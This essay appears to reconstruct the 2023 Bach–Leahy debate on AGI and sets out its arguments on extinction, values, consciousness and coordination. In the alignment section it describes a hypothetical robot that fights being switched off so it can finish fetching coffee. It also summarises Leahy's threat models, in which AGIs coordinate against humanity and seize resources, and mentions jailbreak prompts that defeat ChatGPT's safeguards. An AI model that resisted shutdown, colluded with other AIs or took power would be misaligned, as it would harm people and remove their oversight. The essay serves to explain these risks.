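# Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy's 2023 debate: AGI as the next stage of life or as human extinction

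## The debate, the speakers and the surviving record

In June 2023 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) published a debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between Joscha Bach, a German cognitive scientist, and Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture. AGI is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Both men expected to see it within their lifetimes. Bach regards it as a likely next step in the history of life and mind. Leahy thinks it will end in human extinction unless people coordinate to prevent that.

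The conversation first went out live. Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) then apologised for the quality and put a better version on YouTube on 19 June (Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy [HQ VERSION]* (2023)). MLST's podcast version, *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), followed a day later. It lasts an hour and 31 minutes, and according to its notes, Bach's sound is poor for the first ten minutes. Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar run the show, according to MLST's own page. The episode notes don't name the host, but it was almost certainly Scarfe, because fourteen minutes in Leahy remarks that he doesn't want "Tim" to die.

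Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit the values it ought to serve. In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Leahy illustrates the difficulty with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. A person who gives that order assumes many limits without stating them, such as not going through the wall, running over the cat or throwing grandma out of the way. The robot has none of these limits. It will also fight anyone who reaches for the off switch, even without a will to live, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. The robot in this example fails to account for what its owner plainly wants. Bach and Leahy spent much of their time on the harder question of whose values a machine cleverer than its owner should have.

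Extinction risk is the chance that all humans die. It doesn't include the collapse of a civilization that some people would survive, a distinction that matters especially with Bach. In The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a three-hour interview from later in 2023, he sounds like Leahy when he says that "per default, we are dead". When the interviewer presses him, he explains that he means the end of a peaceful technological society, and not necessarily the end of the species.

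### The speakers

Bach works on cognitive architecture, which means building computer models of how a whole mind fits together rather than programs that do one task well. He took his doctorate at Osnabrück in 2006 with a thesis on "motivated cognition", according to the encyclopedia article *Joscha Bach*, and one of his supervisors was the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Bach's MicroPsi project turned Dörner's theory of the mind into software. Big Think's *Joscha Bach* describes how researchers build virtual agents, place them in a computer model and study how emotion, motivation and cognition affect one another. This approach draws little on the large language models that were in the news in 2023.

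Before the debate, Bach had worked at the MIT Media Lab, Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics and Intel Labs, which he left in January 2023. While at Intel he spoke publicly about machine consciousness, meaning subjective experience in an artificial system, and Intel reissued a podcast interview with him on the subject after ChatGPT appeared. He holds the unusual view that "only a simulation can be conscious," as he says in *Joscha Bach*, a profile for the philosophy festival HowTheLightGetsIn. On this view, the brain is a physical system and is not itself conscious, but it runs a model of a self, and consciousness is a property of that model. Consciousness would then not depend on neurons in particular, so an artificial mind could in principle have it too. This belief may help explain why he thinks of AGI more as a descendant than as a weapon.

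Leahy's background was in language models. He worked as an engineer at the German company Aleph Alpha and co-founded EleutherAI, which ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy* describes as an early, successful open-source community for such models and an early home for discussion of their risks. In The Inside View, Bach recounts with some admiration how Leahy, then a student in Munich, realized that he could build something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Leahy had spare cloud credits, found a way to get more, and ended up with a model that was weaker than GPT-3 but "somewhere in the ballpark". Bach concluded that talented outsiders can still enter the field. The interviewer, Michaël Trazzi, was less impressed by this conclusion, and estimated that EleutherAI's model arrived a year or two after GPT-3 and was perhaps ten times smaller.

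Leahy, who once gave language models away and now wants them stopped, was alarmed about AI well before ChatGPT existed. Scarfe interviewed him on the show while he was at Aleph Alpha, and according to the notes Machine Learning Street Talk published with that episode, he called alignment "philosophy with a deadline" and held that AI "will go wrong by default". He later founded Conjecture, which pursued what he called cognitive emulation, a plan for AI that works in human-like ways and stays within roughly human limits.

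By the time of the debate, Leahy was also an experienced public advocate. Three days after the video appeared, he was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), and four days later he was on Bankless' *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb with Connor Leahy*.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Leahy soon appeared on the institute's podcast to discuss GPT-4 and how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* lists a rebroadcast of that interview. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published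 a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers and company heads signed it.

Not every signatory was alarmed. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but on 1 June he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he expected people to see any new security risks coming long before they arrived. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements. Still, the letters had moved discussion of human extinction from specialist forums into ordinary news. In July the moderator of a panel on AI safety, whose transcript is in Aaronson's *Archive for July, 2023* (2023), conceded that certain corners of the internet had already discussed the topic exhaustively.

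So Bach and Leahy were not introducing anybody to the idea. Their audience had had three months of it.

### What the written record holds

The recording is the final authority on what either man said. The written record is much less complete. MLST's notes link to a Google document with a transcript and a longer summary, but the transcript doesn't seem to circulate anywhere else. The written sources that do circulate vary in reliability. They are a set of timestamped quotations, MLST's episode description and chapter list, and some passages that people quoted or recalled in later interviews.

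A comment beneath the video contains fifteen quotations, seven from Bach and eight from Leahy. They are the best part of the surviving record because a listener can check any of them against the recording in a few seconds. They are spread very unevenly across the chapters of the conversation.

| Chapter | Starts at | Length (minutes, rounded) | Quotations from Bach | Quotations from Leahy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
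| Introduction and Background | 0:00:00 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Different Perspectives on AGI | 0:02:54 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| The Importance of AGI | 0:13:59 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Existential Risks and the Future of Humanity | 0:23:24 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Coherence and Coordination in Society | 0:36:21 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Possibilities and Future of AGI | 0:40:53 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence and alignment | 0:44:08 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
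| The role of values in AI alignment | 1:08:32 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| The future of AGI and merging with AI | 1:18:33 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The limits of AI alignment | 1:22:14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The scalability of intelligence | 1:23:06 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Closing statements and future prospects | 1:26:15 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The longest chapter by far concerns coherence, the ability of a person, a society or an AI to act as one agent with consistent aims. The list has no quotation from Bach in that chapter, or at any point in the fifty minutes from 24:24 to 1:14:42, so it gives only Leahy's side of the central argument. Three of Bach's seven quotations come from the opening ten minutes, when his sound was bad. The quotations also contain the kind of errors that speech-recognition software makes. In one, Leahy describes a future in which machines coordinate against humanity "and it just came over forever", where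 he presumably said "game over". The gist of each quotation is probably reliable, but it would be unwise to base an argument on a single odd word.

MLST's description covers more. It is five paragraphs long and has no named author. It includes some positions of Bach's for which there is no quotation, such as that global control of AI is unrealistic and that nobody can formally specify "human values" because individuals determine their own. Bach makes similar arguments in The Inside View, so the report is believable.

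The description makes Leahy sound more hopeful than he was. It ends by saying that both men "expressed optimism about the possibility of building beneficial AGI". This is technically true, since Leahy believes beneficial AGI is possible and says in his closing statement that he would like the outcomes Bach likes. But he doesn't think anyone will reach them without a deliberate and successful effort to change course. At 37:45 he says, "By default, humanity ends in ruin." In the description, this becomes the much milder claim that the default outcome "likely leads to an undesirable scenario".

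The description also gives an incomplete picture of Bach. It fairly presents him as uncertain about how AI progress will unfold, but he was not uncertain about whether AGI would come. Before the sixth minute he had said that it "is going to happen". Someone who read only the description would conclude that the speakers were two cautious optimists who agreed on a good deal. The quotations are from a much sharper disagreement, in which one man calls AGI among the most exciting developments in the history of science and the other talks about his mother dying.

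Later interviews are the weakest evidence of what happened in the debate, though they are the best evidence of what each man thinks, and the quality varies even within a single interview. In The Inside View, Trazzi reads out a long passage of Leahy's about everyone having a "pocket AGI". The passage looks close to verbatim and is not among the fifteen quotations. It begins by granting that Bach is correct about something, but the written record does not include what Bach had just said. Elsewhere, Trazzi tells Bach that he predicted, "I think" in this debate, that European rules would wreck 80 per cent of AI research. Bach does not dispute this and goes on to complain about cookie banners, so he may well have said it, but the claim rests on Trazzi's hedged recollection months later.

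Bach's recollection of Leahy's argument should also be treated with care. He tells Trazzi that it amounts to Leahy not wanting himself or his mother to die, "full stop". Trazzi objects that this was only the simplest moral truth Leahy relied on, not all he cared about. The quotation at 14:16 at least partly supports Trazzi, because Leahy also includes Scarfe and Bach among the people he doesn't want to die.

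"Next stage" accurately describes what Bach believes about AGI, but the written evidence doesn't show that he used the phrase with Leahy. It appears in none of the quotations and nowhere in MLST's description. Bach uses it in The Inside View, where he says that if new kinds of molecules can think, feel, be conscious and integrate with us, "then life will transcend into the next stage". The closest match in the quotations is Leahy's remark that AGI is "the latest step in this chain". He goes straight on to nuclear war, so he seems to mean a chain of dangerous technologies rather than forms of life.

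The word "extinction" is also absent from the quotations and the description, although Leahy's talk of ruin comes close to it. He does use the word elsewhere. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), he says that extinction risks concern him most, and that if a more intelligent species wanted humanity's resources, he would expect that species to win.

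## The two futures described in the debate

The four earliest quotations in MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023) are all Bach's, so he seems to have spoken first and at some length. At 5:42 he says AGI is "very likely" to arrive within our lifetimes and "quite possibly very soon". When he explains his excitement half a minute later, he mentions the history of philosophy before the history of science, which is unusual in a conversation about AI risk. He has spent his career modelling the mind, and presumably hopes a thinking machine would settle some old arguments about what thinking is.

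Bach then turns to the other people who argue about AI, and at 9:10 he says that several groups form their opinions from group dynamics and incentives. A minute later he says that an AI which says racist or sexist things will have an extremely bad influence on society. He was probably paraphrasing one of those groups rather than stating his own worry, since in The Inside View he complains that OpenAI made its product worse to placate people who fear politically incorrect output.

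Leahy's first quotation, at 14:16, is his remark about not wanting his mother and the others to die. It comes seventeen seconds into a chapter titled "The Importance of AGI", which is a strange and surely deliberate way to begin on that topic. Bach had given AGI a place in the history of ideas, and Leahy answered with a list of people it might kill. At 16:42 he adds that he cares about his friends and family having fun and "doing cool things", not about "the unfolding of thermodynamic and efficient processes".

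In thermodynamic terms, living things stay ordered by taking in energy while most of the world runs down. One can describe the whole history of life this way, with AGI as the newest and most capable means of maintaining order. Bach reasons similarly in The Inside View. He describes agency as the ability to change the future, and says that living things use it to resist entropy (roughly, disorder) and that AI will have to do the same. Leahy's objection, as far as one can tell from two sentences, concerns value rather than physics. A process can be efficient and last for billions of years without containing anything that a person has reason to want.

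At 20:03 he compares AGI with nuclear war and says many of the arguments about one apply to the other. The quotation ends before he says which ones. He may have been thinking of fatalism, since many intelligent people once thought nuclear war was inevitable and it hasn't happened.

The conversation then moves to existential risk. At 24:24, Bach says our civilization is not very coherent. He describes it as "pretty much like an irresponsible child", playful and keen to explore, and says that as a species we have no regard for our own survival or for life on earth.

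Leahy makes a similar point thirteen minutes later, at 37:45, when he says that ruin is the default "for any intelligent species that can't coordinate" and can't coherently pursue its values, "whatever those values might be". The claim doesn't mention AI and would apply to any sufficiently dangerous technology, though AGI is the one Leahy worries about most. It also doesn't depend on his own values, since a society that wanted only Bach's long future of minds would still fail to get it if it couldn't coordinate.

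No quotation survives from the next chapter, on possible futures, but in another comment under the video, a listener asks why Bach assumes, at 42:47, that our reality is an "attractor". An attractor is a state that a system reaches from many different starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on its side. Leahy may still have been answering this idea at 56:16, when he talks about a "global minimum", the lowest point in the whole landscape. If people can't steer away from it, he says, "we are fucked" and it's time to be with one's family. Leahy was running an alignment company, so he obviously didn't accept that people can't steer away.

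Three minutes later, at 59:08, he describes how humanity would lose. Either one AGI with more or less random values wins, or several do. Leahy expects several AGIs to coordinate against humanity rather than keep each other in check, as rival states sometimes do, because superintelligent systems would be coherent. In his view, humanity's ruin comes from lacking this ability to coordinate.

In his surviving remarks, he asserts this without arguing for it. Coherent agents with different goals still have reasons to fight. In The Inside View, Bach worries that AIs and human players will fight so hard that the planet gets "basically formatted" before anything interesting grows back. That would be no better for humans, but it is a different disaster and would take different work to prevent.

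The only quotation in the chapter on values concerns free will. At 1:14:42 Bach says the subject is too deep to do justice to, then defines free will as an agent's representation that it is making a decision for the first time under uncertainty. Someone who hesitates over a job offer and then accepts it has free will in this sense, whether or not physics had already fixed the answer. The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't give Leahy anything he needs, because everybody on earth could have this kind of free will while civilization rolled towards the bottom of the bowl.

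The only guide to the last part of the conversation before the closing statements is the description that Machine Learning Street Talk published with the episode. According to it, Bach thinks that AGI may become part of everything in the world, including human minds and bodies. He probably didn't have brain implants in mind, since in The Inside View he says that Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, is going about it the wrong way. He would prefer an "empathetic AI" that a person could resonate with far more closely than people do with each other, until the person's mind extended into the machine and eventually moved there.

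According to the description's summary of the short chapter on how far intelligence can scale, Leahy accepts that AI has limits but doubts we will reach them before humanity is in danger, because even a modestly superhuman system could be enough. In an interview with Clearer Thinking that week, he asked the host to imagine a thousand copies of an AI as clever as John von Neumann, one of the quickest mathematicians of the twentieth century, with no mercy and no need for sleep. He thought this would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war. His argument therefore doesn't require an almost godlike machine, an idea that critics often attack.

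In his closing statement, at 1:26:21, Bach says he is grateful to be alive at this point in history, which he calls one of the most fascinating things humanity can experience "during its run". He does expect that run to end at some point. In an interview with The Inside View, he explains that humanity doesn't seem to him like the kind of species that lasts for tens of millions of years. But he never calls for human extinction, and he says in the same interview that he doesn't want to build AI that takes over the world, or risky AI of any kind.

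Leahy's closing statement, at 1:29:01, is friendlier than most of the debate before it. He says living side by side with a "beautiful nice AGI" would be "awesome", though he still doesn't expect it by default.

### Where they disagreed

The men disagreed about what makes a future good. Leahy starts from particular people and whether they are alive and enjoying themselves. In his quoted remarks, Bach is excited about AGI but doesn't explain what would make its arrival good. In The Inside View, he says that there is "much, much more in store on this planet than us", and that locking in our present primitive state seems unethical to him. Bach could call a world full of curious, happy artificial minds and no humans good, though perhaps sad for us, while Leahy would have to count the loss of everyone he loves before considering the benefits.

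Still, their positions are closer than they seem in the early exchanges. At 59:08 Leahy objected that a random AGI wouldn't care about "cosmopolitan life on earth", which includes far more than his friends and family. When Trazzi asked Bach how he plays his long game from day to day, Bach said he mostly tries to survive until his children leave home and to be good to the people close to him. Trazzi pointed out that this was close to Leahy's values. Bach agreed, but added that he is also a vegetarian for the sake of cows that don't care about him.

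They also disagreed about whether anyone can specify "human values", according to MLST's description, which is the only surviving source for this part of the debate. Bach thinks nobody can. Leahy thinks people could find some values and priorities that most humans endorse, and that these would help with alignment even if everyone kept arguing about the rest.

These positions are compatible, because Bach denies that a complete list exists, while Leahy needs only a short one. To refute Leahy, Bach would have to show that the overlap between people is too small to guide a powerful machine. He comes closest in The Inside View, when he discusses the film *Conan the Barbarian*. Asked what is best in life, Conan says it is to crush his enemies and hear the lamentations of their women. Bach finds this horrible, but he thinks it has "full integrity" for a barbarian warrior, and that humans have always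 adopted whatever values helped them dominate.

I doubt this example would trouble Leahy much. He can accept that values change with circumstances, as it shows, and still hold that people share some of them. In Bach's own retelling, Conan's story begins with somebody killing his mother in front of him, and Conan presumably didn't want her to die.

In The Inside View, Bach says it is "pretty much certain" that someone will build AGI, but he thinks people can influence who builds it and how. He compares AGI to a wall that we can't avoid hitting, although we can change its shape and perhaps make it permeable. According to MLST's description, Leahy thinks humanity could develop both the technology and the coordination for a beneficial AGI, given enough time and effort.

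The crux is whether people can control when AGI arrives, because Leahy's plan depends on AGI not arriving until they know how to build it safely. If nobody can control the date, people have to work with whatever time they get, and Bach's advice to influence the builders looks like the best available. Leahy's remark about going home to one's family describes what follows if people have no control, which is a good reason to hope that they have some and to try using it, but isn't evidence that they do.

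Regulation raises the same problem in practice, and again only the description covers it. Bach thought global control unrealistic. He accepted that rules might address some concerns, but not that they could stop progress. Leahy thought regulation difficult but worth exploring, a surprisingly mild position for someone who expects ruin unless people coordinate. They also disagree here about the nuclear comparison, at least if Leahy meant it hopefully. Bach argues in The Inside View that states with nuclear weapons stopped other states from getting them, and that the leading powers never agreed to go without them. If he's right, non-proliferation is a poor precedent for a world in which nobody builds AGI, though it might still be a precedent for one in which very few do.

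### What they agreed on

Bach compares humanity to an irresponsible child, and Leahy says our species can't coordinate. These diagnoses are much the same, but the two men draw opposite conclusions. Leahy thinks AGI will go badly because a civilization that can't hold to a joint course won't build it carefully. Bach hopes AI will help with this problem. In The Inside View, he imagines everyone consulting a private AI about their decisions, even whether to buy a product. The AI would work out the consequences for the whole species, which might create the coherence we lack.

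Both could be right, in which case the order of events matters a great deal. Bach's private advisers would have to be trustworthy and widely used before anyone built something dangerous. Bach gives no reason to expect that order, and Leahy's only reason to expect the reverse is the general one that an uncoordinated species tends not to do the careful thing first.

They also agree that much of human intelligence lies outside any one brain. At 38:23 Leahy says people underestimate how much of it is in social networks, tools, culture and the environment. MLST's description attributes a stronger view to Bach, that general intelligence emerges from civilization and that individuals can't achieve much of it alone. In The Inside View, Bach says he could never have worked out the nature of language and representation in a single lifetime, and that he needed more than a thousand years of other people's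 thinking.

Bach and Leahy seem to have made little use of this agreement, though it bears on both futures. If intelligence is mostly in the culture, then an AI that has absorbed the culture is less alien than it looks, and Bach's description of AI as a descendant makes more sense. But such an AI also starts with most of what made humans powerful and can copy itself, which is closer to Leahy's thousand von Neumanns.

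Both men would welcome coexistence. Bach's condition, according to the description, is that humans and AGI develop a shared purpose and an incentive to align with each other. Leahy wants somebody to do the work first. I don't see why these should conflict, since a shared purpose is one of the things somebody would have to work on.

### "Next stage of life" and "extinction"

The two descriptions of the future could both be true, since AGI could be the next stage of life and also kill everybody. "Next stage of life" is mainly a claim about what would be valuable, and "extinction" is a claim about what is likely.

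Leahy told Clearer Thinking that humans control the planet and chimps don't because humans are more intelligent. He argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, resources and knowledge, so a very intelligent system with almost any goal will seek these and disempower whoever is in the way, even if it hates no one. His argument applies whether or not the system is conscious, beautiful, or the most interesting thing ever to happen on earth.

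Bach's side is clearest in an analogy he gave on The Inside View. Trazzi asked whether he would let his wife and children die if that brought about a thousand AGIs that experienced the world much more fully. Bach didn't answer directly, but asked Trazzi to imagine an intelligent microbe before photosynthesis, when life was mostly thin films and whatever lived on chemicals around undersea vents. Some other microbes are experimenting with sunlight, which will displace much of the existing life, horribly, but will also make possible plants, animals and eventually humans. Bach asked whether the microbe should request a delay of a few billion years.

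Trazzi liked the analogy and accepted the value claim, but objected to the odds. He said the microbes wouldn't press the button if they had a 10 per cent chance of becoming something wonderful and a 90 per cent chance of all dying. Leahy's closing statement implies roughly the same reply. Bach answered Trazzi by talking about the forest in *The Lord of the Rings*.

The analogy is also gentler than the case it is meant to illuminate. Bach points out that the old microbes didn't die out, and that their descendants still live around the vents. They were displaced, so the analogy doesn't support a next stage that leaves no humans behind. Bach hopes for a next stage that is conscious and integrated with us. An unconscious AGI that wiped us out would bring extinction without any next stage, and Bach would have as much reason to dread it as Leahy does.

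Bach and Leahy contradict each other on how likely AGI is to destroy humanity. Bach told Trazzi that AGI obliterating humanity in an adversarial act is "possible, but it's not super likely". He also calls himself a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". A longtermist gives great weight to the far future, and by doom Bach means that systems smarter than us will take over many of our decisions. He expects them to decide better than we do.

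When Trazzi asked him for the probability of doom within a hundred years, he said he wasn't sure it made a difference, because even in the best case we gradually evolve into something we no longer care about. But it makes a large difference to people alive now, because they get to live out their lives if humanity changes gradually.

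## The fuller arguments each speaker made outside the debate

### Death

In the debate itself, Leahy had raised the fate of people now alive. In the passage that Trazzi read out on The Inside View, Leahy grants that it would be good if everyone had a "pocket AGI", a personal machine that shared human values and worked as part of its owner's thinking. But he says someone has to figure out how to build one, and "if you don't do that, you die, Joscha, you die."

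Bach replied that he expects to die within about thirty years anyway, that Trazzi will die too, perhaps a little later, and that AGI at least makes this uncertain. This is a fair point about one person's prospects. An eighty-year-old who thinks AGI might cure ageing could sensibly take a gamble that a twenty-year-old would refuse, and Trazzi said something similar.

Bach says his parents are content to leave once they have done what their generation had to do, and that people reach into the future by having children. He can accept his own death because other people will carry on. Extinction would kill them too, so the certainty that each person dies doesn't make the death of everyone any easier to accept. When Trazzi objected along these lines, Bach said his point was that consciousness happens to run on human brains and could run on something else, not that human lives don't matter.

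Bach also thinks personal identity is a fiction. Deep sleep interrupts consciousness, and on his account the brain creates a new person every morning. This person inherits yesterday's memories and the consequences of yesterday's decisions, so the brain constructs a story about one continuing self to keep track of credit and blame. He says people who give up the story lose their fear of death.

Maybe they do, but fear isn't the only thing wrong with dying. If Bach is right that nobody lasts longer than a day, some eight billion new people wake up every morning. Extinction would still be a great loss, because no more of them would ever exist.

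In his reply, Bach agrees that good AGI won't happen by magic, but he thinks the field has plenty of frightened people and too few who study how an AI could come to share purposes with us. He calls this "the most important AI safety research in the world". He thinks it would require conscious AI, because current training only teaches a model that some answers are punished, and he wants a machine that can work out for itself why an action is wrong. He would start small, perhaps with something like a cat, under safety rules like those in biotechnology.

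Leahy argued on Clearer Thinking that understanding what people want might not be enough. ChatGPT could already explain quite well what its makers wanted from it, he said, but its good conduct would vanish when a user typed in a prompt designed to defeat its safeguards. The hard part is getting a system to care about what people want. Bach's cat example doesn't do much to answer this, because he says himself that cats cooperate with us partly to avoid having to find their own food, and a superintelligence wouldn't have that need.

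### Morality

Leahy has little patience for the idea that AI might deserve to replace us. When Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, raised it, Leahy's practical answer was that society has prisons for people who want to kill other people. He then said, more sympathetically, that most people who talk this way are in pain, and described a blogger who wrote at length that humanity should stop reproducing, until doctors cured her gut disorder and she lost interest in the subject. He gave an obscenity as his "true answer". These replies don't address the position of Bach, who doesn't want to kill anyone and has a theory about what AI should serve.

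Bach objects that Leahy treats his preferences as fixed. On that view, Leahy doesn't want his mother to die, other people want other things, and they can only negotiate. Bach compares this to stealing chocolate because one likes it. He says preferences can change, and parents change theirs all the time. They may hate the dentist, but they make themselves want to take their children there.

The is-ought gap, which the philosopher David Hume described in the eighteenth century, underlies this. Facts about how things are can't by themselves prove how they ought to be. "Smoking causes cancer" doesn't imply "you shouldn't smoke" without the further premise that you shouldn't ruin your health. Bach accepts this, and points out that murder doesn't become good because people commit it. But he also says that an "ought" can only come from an "is", meaning that we have to work out our duties from the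 conditions of our existence and the consequences of our actions.

Such facts narrow the options, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but they don't supply the goal. Bach starts from the goal that agency should reach as far into the future as it can, just as Leahy started from concern for his mother.

His examples don't weaken Leahy's position much either. A child's dislike of the dentist gives way to a deeper wish for healthy teeth, but it's hard to say what deeper wish should override not wanting everyone to die. The chocolate thief wants something at the shopkeeper's expense, whereas nearly everyone Leahy wants to keep alive wants that too.

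Trazzi asked whether Bach would let him kill the family dog for $10 if he then erased every memory of it. Bach said no and gave no reason. One dog is unlikely to affect the long-term future of agency, so Bach seems to have at least one conviction that doesn't come from his theory. Trazzi read Leahy's mother as playing the same part in Leahy's argument as the dog does in Bach's answer.

Bach's theory is that we should align AI with whatever agent plays the longest game. He takes the idea of God as the best possible agent from Thomas Aquinas, and says that AI should align with God, "the longest player". He uses "god" to mean a model of an agent that exists across many brains, not a supernatural being. He
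 compares this to the Dalai Lama, an office that passes from one body to the next. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he says that cancer plays a shorter game than the organism it grows in. A tumour does well for a while and then dies with its host.

This explains well what is wrong with being short-sighted, but it doesn't show that the longest game is the best one. Microbes around undersea vents have lasted billions of years, far longer than any animal, yet Bach plainly prefers animals. He also regards medieval society, which lasted for centuries, as a world built on forms of slavery. He could reply, as he roughly told Trazzi, that suffering and violence are a kind of friction, and that complex systems tend to reduce friction over time. But that is a prediction about history, and a stable tyranny with good machines might prove it wrong. In practice, he also asks for more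 consciousness and complexity, and these seem to matter more to him than how long the game lasts.

They also explain his interest in "mind children", artificial minds regarded as our descendants. He once tweeted that he doesn't want to die, but wants even more for our mind children to live. When Trazzi asked whether he cared about them more than his own children, Bach said he cares about all his children. He would hand decisions over to AI "only if we make the AI right", and he didn't see anyone doing that. By default, he said, we get stupid AI first. Much like Leahy with his coffee robot, he compared the systems of 2023 to golems, the clay servants of Jewish legend that follow whatever script someone puts under their tongue.

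### Whether a successor would feel anything

Bach's hope depends on machines being able to have experiences, which is still disputed. In 2026 the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Nature* that AI built on silicon "is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it gets. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming's *Unconscious by default?* (2026) sets out their three lines of argument. They distinguish intelligence from consciousness, doubt that running the right computation is enough to produce consciousness, and draw on theories in which the material matters. Bach's view that consciousness belongs to a model the brain runs is a version of the computational view they reject. But he wouldn't object to their verdict on the chatbots of 2023. He told Trazzi that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe a language model was sentient,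 had fallen for an imitation, since the model claimed to meditate but couldn't even sit.

Fleming objects to the first argument because, he says, Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly that it covers anything a system does. Any ability a psychologist could measure then counts as intelligence and can never count as a sign of consciousness. He would rather compare conscious with unconscious processing, as researchers do with humans, to find out which functions go with consciousness. One of them is metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Experiments could then test whether such functions need a biological body.

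He is right that a definition can't settle this. But he says little about the other two arguments, and he doesn't conclude that any existing machine is conscious. He also makes a suggestion Bach might like less, that moral status could rest on biology itself, including the frailty of living things and their persistence against entropy. A machine might then do everything we associate with consciousness and still have no moral claim on us. Bach could answer that AI will have to resist entropy too.

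If Seth, Block and Tononi are right, Bach's next stage of life would have no one to enjoy it, and the conscious AI he wants safety researchers to study couldn't exist, at least on today's hardware. Seth (2026) adds in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that trying to create conscious AI is a bad idea in any case.

Leahy's argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, argues that people who think a conscious AI must be dangerous are confusing consciousness with intelligence.

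### Coordination

On The Inside View, Bach compared humanity's predicament to that of locusts. Most of the time they are harmless grasshoppers, but they can switch to breeding and eating as fast as possible. Once enough of them switch, the others have to join in, because the food will disappear whatever they do. The whole group is worse off for years. Bach wasn't sure he had the biology right and invited corrections, but his argument depends only on the incentives. If one country chose to consume less, others would overtake it.

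Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by breaking a deal, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. Bach's example of a solution is the speed limit. Every driver would like to go as fast as possible, but if they all did, crashes would block the road. So drivers pay taxes for police who may punish them for speeding, and on average everyone arrives sooner.

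A race to build AGI can have the same structure. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from Bach or Leahy. Two countries, A and B, have agreed not to build it, and each can keep the agreement or break it.

| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A breaks the deal** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

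A does better by breaking the deal whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B keeps it and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it. B has the same incentive, so both break the deal and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

A penalty of more than 2 for breaking the deal, which corresponds to Bach's speed limit, removes the temptation in both cases. If cheats sometimes escape, the penalty must be larger. With a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, it must be above 4.

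The deal can also hold without police if the countries face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each threatens to break the deal forever once the other does. A country that breaks it then gains 2 now but loses 2 in every later round, because both get 1 instead of 3. If each round counts half as much as the one before, the later rounds together count as much as the present one (a half plus a quarter plus an eighth, and so on), so the loss equals the gain. Cooperation can therefore hold if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. Bach relies on this kind of reasoning when he suggests that we treat each other as if we had to face one another for eternity.

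This changes if one defection can end the game. Suppose the first country to build AGI dominates the other for good and collects 5 in every round from then on. Even patient countries then have reason to defect, because 5 forever beats 3 forever. The threat of a later penalty wouldn't help, because nobody would be able to impose it. An AGI agreement would therefore need inspectors who could stop a project before it finished.

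Now suppose that Leahy is right and the winner's AGI kills the winner too. Everybody gets 0, and no country that believed this would break the deal, with or without inspectors. The trouble is that countries may not believe it. On these numbers, a country that puts the chance of extinction below 40 per cent still expects to gain by cheating, because it has more than a 60 per cent chance of getting 5. (This treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. A country that thought it was worse would need less persuading.)

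So what governments think the payoffs are matters a great deal, which helps explain Leahy's public campaigning. He told Clearer Thinking that coordination depends on common knowledge, meaning that politicians have to know that the public sees the danger, and the public has to know that politicians know this. He wanted to walk into any pub and find that people already agreed with him.

Bach doubts that delay would help even if countries could agree on it. "Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" he asked Trazzi. He argued that if governments had held back cars, we would have got them later and they would have been worse. He expects useful AI rules to come about as internet laws did, in response to problems. He granted that AI could be the first technology for which this approach fails, but said that would be "somewhat surprising".

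Car accidents, however, kill a few people at a time, and the survivors write the rules, so the argument doesn't carry over to an accident that leaves no survivors. Bach doesn't apply it to germs either, and thinks open publication is a bad idea there. Leahy thinks people can react to exponential growth too early or too late, but never at the right moment.

Bach has a stronger argument about what a ban would have to cover. He suspects that people could already build an AGI by combining existing language models. If so, preventing AGI would mean giving up technology that people already have, perhaps by outlawing the chips that train AI above a certain scale. And researchers who couldn't use large models might invent more efficient ones, which could be harder to control.

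### From proposals to bills

In 2023 Leahy had a technical plan as well as a political one. Conjecture's cognitive emulation would produce each answer with a record of its reasoning that a person could check step by step. Leahy gave the example of his laptop, which no single person fully understands, though an engineer or a book can explain each part. He took this to show that thinking in steps humans can follow is enough to build remarkable things. Greenberg objected that scientists often rely on hunches. Leahy agreed, and said neural networks could supply the hunches inside a larger system that people could inspect.

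Leahy said this wouldn't solve alignment. If someone asked such a system to shoot them in the foot, he said, it would take off the whole leg, and if someone ran it in a loop and told it to build nanotechnology, everyone would die. Labs would therefore have to guard it as closely as states guard military secrets, and stop publishing their research. The technical plan could only work if governments stopped the race. He compared company heads who carry on despite putting the risk of extinction at 10 or 20 per cent to drunk drivers who should lose their keys.

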